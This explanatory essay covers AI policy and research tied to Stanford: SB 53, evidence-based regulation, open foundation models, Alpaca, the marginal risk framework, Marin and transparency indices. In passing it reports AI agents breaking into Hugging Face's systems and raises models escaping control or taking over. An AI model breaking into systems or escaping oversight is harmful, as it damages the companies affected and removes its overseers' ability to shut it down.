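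SB 53 follows the report most closely on incidents. It also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk they find in their internal use of models. The default is every three months, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A dangerous model could cause harm inside the company that built it before its release, and reports tied to public release would miss that.

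Independent evaluation was weakened the most. Mayer Brown (2025) lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover, including the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. But a developer can comply by saying that it makes little use of them. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) also noted that the bill set no standards for what the disclosures should contain, which makes companies' frameworks hard to compare.

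The whistleblower rules ended up narrower than the report had suggested. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticized late amendments that made fewer people eligible for protection. Contractors may not qualify, nor may engineers who discover a danger outside their own job. These gaps are serious because the law relies on insiders to contradict a company's account of itself.

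The $500 million revenue threshold also departs from the report. Chayes and colleagues were wary of general thresholds based on a developer's size, because a small company can build a powerful model. The threshold spares start-ups some paperwork, but it exempts a small company with a powerful model from the heavier duties.

The law requires the California Department of Technology to review recent evidence by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and recommend whether to change definitions such as "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. The department gathered public comments until June 2026 and held workshops. On September 25, HAI published a paper for those workshops by Reich and Deirdre Mulligan, a Berkeley professor who had reviewed the draft of the California report. They gave the department concrete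 recommendations on how to carry out the transparency requirements, according to Stanford HAI's *Foundation Models* page.

The two of them were working on the part of the law where details matter most. How useful a disclosure is depends on how specific it is and whether outsiders can check it. Definitions matter too, because the number of operations used to train a model is only an indirect measure of what it can do. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, a fixed threshold will miss those models.

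SB 53 also set up a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California. The state thus took up Li and Etchemendy's older cause, although the cluster doesn't exist yet.

### Can a legislature afford to wait?

The main objection to policy based on evidence is that convincing evidence of a catastrophic risk may not arrive until the catastrophe happens. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie report on carrying out SB 53, calls this an "evidence dilemma". A government may lock in rules that don't work if it acts early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits.

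They see SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, the state checks what they say, and legislators use the results to write better laws. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks evidence-based policy means doing nothing, because the law makes companies produce evidence the public wouldn't otherwise have. It is a weaker answer to someone who expects disaster soon, because a report to the Office of Emergency Services doesn't stop a model.

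Cuéllar co-wrote the report and has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies the law covers. The report discloses this and says he did the work while at Carnegie. The move still shows how few experts governments can call on, and how easily they switch between checking the companies and working for them.

As late as May 2026, an executive order by Newsom praised the California report's recommendations on "evidence-based policymaking" (Governor of California, 2026). Dozens of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in then tested that approach. On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to study mandatory verification and emergency shutdowns, and he appointed a group of advisors that included Reich.

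The agencies' proposals came out two months later. Under them, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

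Defenders of the principle can fairly say that this is how it should work, since the state changed its position within weeks of the evidence arriving. The proposed cap on self-improvement even addresses a danger that hasn't fully appeared, which the 2025 report said policy could do.

But two of the main proposals, outside audits and a shutdown power, closely resemble duties in SB 1047, the bill that Li opposed and Newsom vetoed. If he had signed it, the law would already have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models by the time the incidents occurred. Nobody can say whether that would have prevented any of them, since a company may not notice an escape in time to shut the model down. Still, California spent two years without a safeguard that its own agencies now recommend, and it was lucky that the evidence came from break-ins and not from something worse.

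At its best, the principle would require stronger evidence for more burdensome rules. Reporting duties are light and easy to repeal, so a plausible forecast is enough to justify them. A ban on releasing a model is much more burdensome and needs stronger grounds. An emergency shutdown power falls in between, because companies can prepare for it with relatively little effort and the state may never use it. By that standard, Li had reason to resist broad liability in 2024, but she argued against the shutdown requirement more strongly than the evidence at the time justified.

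Matching rules to evidence also helps only if the legislature can act before the danger grows. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that current California law doesn't require developers to accept audits. Developers don't have to use California's new credentials for outside auditors, and the state's registry of auditors doesn't start until 2029. A bill passed in 2027 would ordinarily take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of the legislature votes to treat it as urgent.

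## Foundation models, openness and transparency under Percy Liang

Much of the evidence that HAI's leaders want lawmakers to use concerns foundation models, a term that came from Percy Liang's center. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term, and more than a hundred people signed the report, including Li and Etchemendy.

The Stanford researchers considered several other names before choosing "foundation model." "Language model" was too narrow, because researchers were using the same methods on images, speech and proteins. "Pretrained model" described the training but not the change in how people build AI. "General-purpose model" didn't convey that these models are unfinished and that people have to adapt them to a task. They chose "foundation" because a foundation is also incomplete and can support many different things.

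The word "foundation" also suggests strength, which nobody had demonstrated. Bommasani and colleagues admitted that they couldn't tell whether the foundation was trustworthy, and wrote that "poorly-constructed foundations are a recipe for disaster". But most people who use the term have never seen that warning and may hear "foundation" as praise.

The report's main argument combines two ideas, emergence and homogenization. Emergence means that a system's behavior arises from training and not from a programmer's explicit design. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Users could adapt GPT-3 to a new task by describing it in a prompt, an ability nobody had specifically trained or expected. Homogenization means that developers converge on the same methods and eventually on the same few models. By 2021, almost all of the best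 language systems were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT and T5. Any improvement or defect in one of these models carried over to everything built on it.

Together the two are riskier than either alone, because developers build many products on a model whose flaws nobody fully knows. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested part of this worry. If every employer in a city screened applicants with software built from the same parts, one person could be rejected for every job because of the same mistake. The researchers found that sharing training data appeared to make outcomes more uniform, and then ran further experiments on sharing foundation models.

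### The case for openness

If most AI products rely on a few models, people outside the companies that build those models have a strong reason to examine them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), which Liang wrote with 24 co-authors, sets out the benefits of open weights.

Only the developer of a closed model can decide how it may behave, while anyone can modify an open one. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. Scientists can repeat an experiment on an open model years later, which is impossible if a company has retired the model they used. Some research also needs a model without safety filters. One group simulated people's online behavior, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed.

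Kapoor and colleagues described limits to most of these benefits. For example, researchers can't trace a bias back to the training data from the weights alone, and open models do little to reduce concentration in the chip industry.

They argued that open models reduce homogenization because developers can customize them more. But a free model is also easy for everyone to adopt, and by the 2021 report's reasoning, all the customized versions can inherit its defects. Openness therefore may not make shared flaws rarer, though it helps people find and fix them.

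### Alpaca

In March 2023 Liang's center showed how cheaply academics could build on an open model. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, described the recipe:

1. They started with LLaMA 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters that Meta had recently released to researchers.
2. They took 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people, and used them as examples to prompt OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce more. This gave them 52,000 pairs for less than $500.
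3. They fine-tuned LLaMA on those pairs, which means that they continued its training on a smaller, specialized set of data. This took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100.

Five student authors then compared answers from Alpaca and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. The test was small, and Alpaca still made simple errors, such as naming Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. Even so, a university team had built a model for under $600 that came close to a commercial one on ordinary instructions.

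The team published the data and the training recipe and put a demo online. It later took the demo down because of hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters", but left the code available. These decisions are consistent because the demo let anybody produce harmful text without any skill, while the code was mainly useful to people who could train a model themselves.

Taori and colleagues acknowledged that the recipe might help bad actors but judged that the benefits to research were greater. They added that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, code and weights would add "minimal further risk". Liang and his co-authors were already considering how much a release adds to the dangers that exist without it.

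On the forum LessWrong, *Alpaca a strong open source instruction following model* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky thought people hadn't realized "what a big deal it is" that Stanford had made Alpaca so cheaply. He had a point, because a company that sells access to a closed model also gives customers material for training a copy. OpenAI's terms prohibited competing models, which is one reason Stanford limited Alpaca to academic use, but someone willing to break those terms could still train one.

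### The marginal risk framework

A year later, Kapoor and colleagues turned this way of thinking into a framework. They borrowed from computer security, where analysts begin by describing an attacker and the attacker's goals. The framework has six steps for each kind of misuse. One of the paper's examples is automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to search other software for weaknesses.

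| Step | Question | Answer for vulnerability detection in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how? | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for weaknesses to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Attackers need only one weakness, and they already have automated tools |
| 3. Existing defenses | What protects people now? | Defenders scan their own code, layer their protections and pay outsiders to report bugs |
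| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | The researchers knew of no attacker who had succeeded this way with an open model |
| 5. Ease of defense | Can defenders adapt? | Yes, because they can use the same models to find weaknesses and fix them |
| 6. Assumptions | What must be true for this to hold? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in them, and better models don't dramatically favor attackers |

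They concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also compared open models with closed ones, whose developers can watch for misuse. That advantage is smaller than it sounds, because an attacker and a defender looking for the same weakness may type the same request.

The framework can also count against openness. The same researchers found that open image models posed a considerable marginal risk of fake sexual images of real people. People had fine-tuned these models to depict particular victims, the models could run on a phone, and nobody could recall the copies.

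They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they added that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. A lack of good evidence that open models pose a high risk also doesn't show that the risk is low.

### Does the framework hold for the open models of 2026?

Open models have improved greatly since then. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best of them about four months behind the best closed models in September. So defenders who pay for closed models still have better tools, as assumed in the 2024 analysis, but their lead is short.

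The assumption that better models wouldn't dramatically favor attackers looks much less safe. The Hugging Face break-in shows what a capable model can do to a real company's systems, though it isn't evidence of harm from open weights, because the agents were OpenAI's own. If open models reach the same level a few months later, anyone will be able to run them, and no developer will be able to monitor them or shut them off.

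Timing is another difficulty. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts marginal risk as a useful test but argues that a comparison made on the day of release doesn't settle how much harm can follow. It uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get around a model's safeguards, and later fine-tuning can weaken those safeguards further. The paper recommends repeating the comparison whenever set conditions are met, and testing most heavily any open model that overtakes the closed ones.

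The baseline also changes with each release. If each new open model raised the risk of some attack by 5% over the previous one, every release would look harmless compared with the one before it, but after ten releases the risk would be 1.05^10, or about 1.6, times its starting level. Developers will miss this trend if they consider only what a model adds to what people can already download, but they can detect it by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date in the past.

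The six steps remain a good way to organize the argument, but Kapoor and colleagues expected the answers to change as models and defenses did. Nobody should use their 2024 answer about hacking to justify releasing a powerful model in 2026. They also pointed out that the framework isn't a complete rule for releases, since it doesn't weigh benefits against risks and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

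### Marin

Most "open" models are open only in that people can download their weights. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Marin, which Liang created, goes much further. *Stanford’s Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes it as an "open lab" that shares the whole process of making a model, including the code, the data and how the team prepared the data.

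When the Marin project trained a 32-billion-parameter model in the summer of 2025, one person kept the run going on most days, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). That year Marin joined the nonprofit Open Athena, where its full-time staff grew from one to ten, Hall (2026) wrote in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*.

Marin's researchers publish a forecast of how well a large model will do before they train it, then let anyone watch the training live. This is unusually good scientific practice, because a team that has announced its prediction can't quietly drop it if it fails. In one set of experiments, the researchers could predict the performance of models 300 times larger to within 0.2%. They also publish their mistakes. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes a numerical error that appeared in roughly one run in ten and explains how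 the team fixed it.

Marin released the model Snowball on October 29, 2026. It has 67 billion parameters but uses only about 2 billion of them for each piece of text, which makes it cheaper to run. Feuer (2026) estimated in *Post-Training in the Open* that Snowball was nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. One cause of the gap is post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. Very little good data for this stage is public, and Marin chose not to buy private datasets, although some new labs do.

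The next model is far larger, with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active at a time. It finished the first stage of training on November 5, after 18 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) had given December 1 as the expected date.

Liang's argument for openness requires more than open weights, and Marin provides it. Recht (2026) argues in *The World Is Something We Make* that machine learning has advanced fastest when researchers shared their code, data and tests, which is a historical reason to value Marin's approach. But the foundation of Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife Lori donated the computing power for the 535-billion-parameter run, so the most open project in the field, like the government's research cloud, depends on the goodwill of people who sell chips.

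Marin's safety also depends partly on its models being weaker than those people can already download, because a weaker model adds little risk. If Marin reaches the frontier, as Liang hopes, this will no longer limit the risk, and the project will have published both a frontier model and the instructions for building one.

### Liang and extreme risk

Two of the works that Liang signed briefly discuss the largest dangers. The 2021 report has a chapter on AI safety and alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. It describes reducing the risks of foundation models as "the central challenge" in their further development, from both an ethical and an AI safety standpoint.

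In a 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues mentioned in a footnote that some people connect open models with existential risk through "speculative AI takeover scenarios", but left those scenarios out. That was reasonable for a paper about deliberate misuse by people, but the omission matters because, as they stress, releasing weights is irreversible. Being unable to withdraw an uncontrollable model would be a much bigger problem than being unable to withdraw one that helps scammers.

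Neither text shows that Liang thinks extinction is impossible or even unlikely. He wrote both with others, and a person can call a scenario speculative and still take it seriously. The texts do show that his case for openness focused on misuse, so it offers little reassurance to a reader who mainly fears loss of control.

### Measuring models and the companies behind them

Liang also created HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a framework for testing different models under the same conditions. The Alpaca team planned to use it for a more rigorous evaluation than its own small comparison. CRFM and researchers at MIT and Princeton publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures what companies disclose.

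*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) scores developers on 100 indicators, each a question with a definite answer, such as whether the developer discloses the size of its model. About a third concern the "upstream" resources used to build the model, including data, labor and computing power. Another third concern the model itself, and the rest cover its "downstream" use. A developer gets one point for each indicator it satisfies, for a maximum score of 100.

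In 2023, ten companies averaged 37 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The highest score was 54 and the lowest was 12, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. In 2024 the average rose to 58 and the highest score to 85. In the December 2025 edition, the average for 13 companies fell to about 41, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, the highest of any year, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

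*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) presents the fall as a loss of earlier progress. Some of it surely was, but three other things changed at the same time:

- The questions became harder. The researchers raised the standard for several indicators and added new ones on subjects such as how companies acquire data and monitor use.
- Four companies were new to the Index, and all four scored below the average.
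- Fewer companies cooperated. The share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, and the researchers had to collect the information on six companies themselves, partly with an AI agent.

Comparing only the nine companies that appeared in both 2024 and 2025 removes the second problem but not the others. Seven of their scores fell and two rose. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, which is probably too much for harder questions alone to explain. Most of the other declines were under ten points and could easily be due to the new indicators.

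Comparing companies within one edition is safer. Of the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025, while AI21 and Anthropic moved up to first and second.

Supporters of open models have reason to dislike the scoring. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their weights but scored 32 and 26. Some indicators also cover how people use a model, which a developer normally can't observe once people run it on their own machines. A company could therefore lose points for releasing its weights.

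The 2025 results weaken this complaint, because the five open-weight developers outscored the eight closed ones on average in all three domains, including downstream use. The Index is also right not to treat downloadable weights as full disclosure, since they don't show where the training data came from. But a single total hides the difference between publishing a model and publishing documents about it. Readers who care about independent research should look at the separate indicators as well as the ranking.

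Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concluded that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it. That is a good argument for disclosure laws such as SB 53. Companies could refuse to take part in the Index with few consequences, and in 2025 most of the companies contacted refused.

### Bommasani and STABL

Rishi Bommasani has done the most to bring these ideas into law. He worked on the California report that shaped SB 53, and he lists himself on his website as an independent expert chair of the code of practice that clarifies the EU's AI Act.

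On November 10, 2026 he started a nonprofit research organization with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two of his co-authors on the marginal risk paper. They call it STABL, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, gave four theses:

1. Advanced AI is a transformative technology that could benefit society broadly.
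2. The speed at which people and organizations change will limit the pace of transformation more than progress in AI's abilities will.
3. Existing institutions are a source of stability, but they need serious reform.
4. Society needs many defenses against AI risks. Alignment is only one of them, and resilience, the most neglected, must become central.

The founders place themselves between two groups. One, which includes many heads of AI companies and some of their fiercest critics, expects superintelligence to overcome every practical obstacle. The other wants to fit AI into existing institutions. In medicine, the first group predicts rapid cures, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. STABL would ask how to make the trials faster without making them less safe.

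They also intend to measure whether AI can automate AI research, which could sharply speed up progress in the field. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models, since a result like this can go out of date in months.

The fourth thesis continues the argument of the 2024 paper. STABL's founders expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they have less confidence in keeping models from people who would misuse them than in preparing for misuse. Recent politics supports their forecast. According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

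But the second thesis creates a problem for the fourth. If organizations change slowly, hospitals, water companies and town governments will also be slow to build up their defenses. A small group of criminals doesn't need committee approval and can start using a new model on the day it comes out. STABL proposes reforming institutions so that they adapt faster. That is worth doing but will take years, and open models are only about four months behind closed ones.
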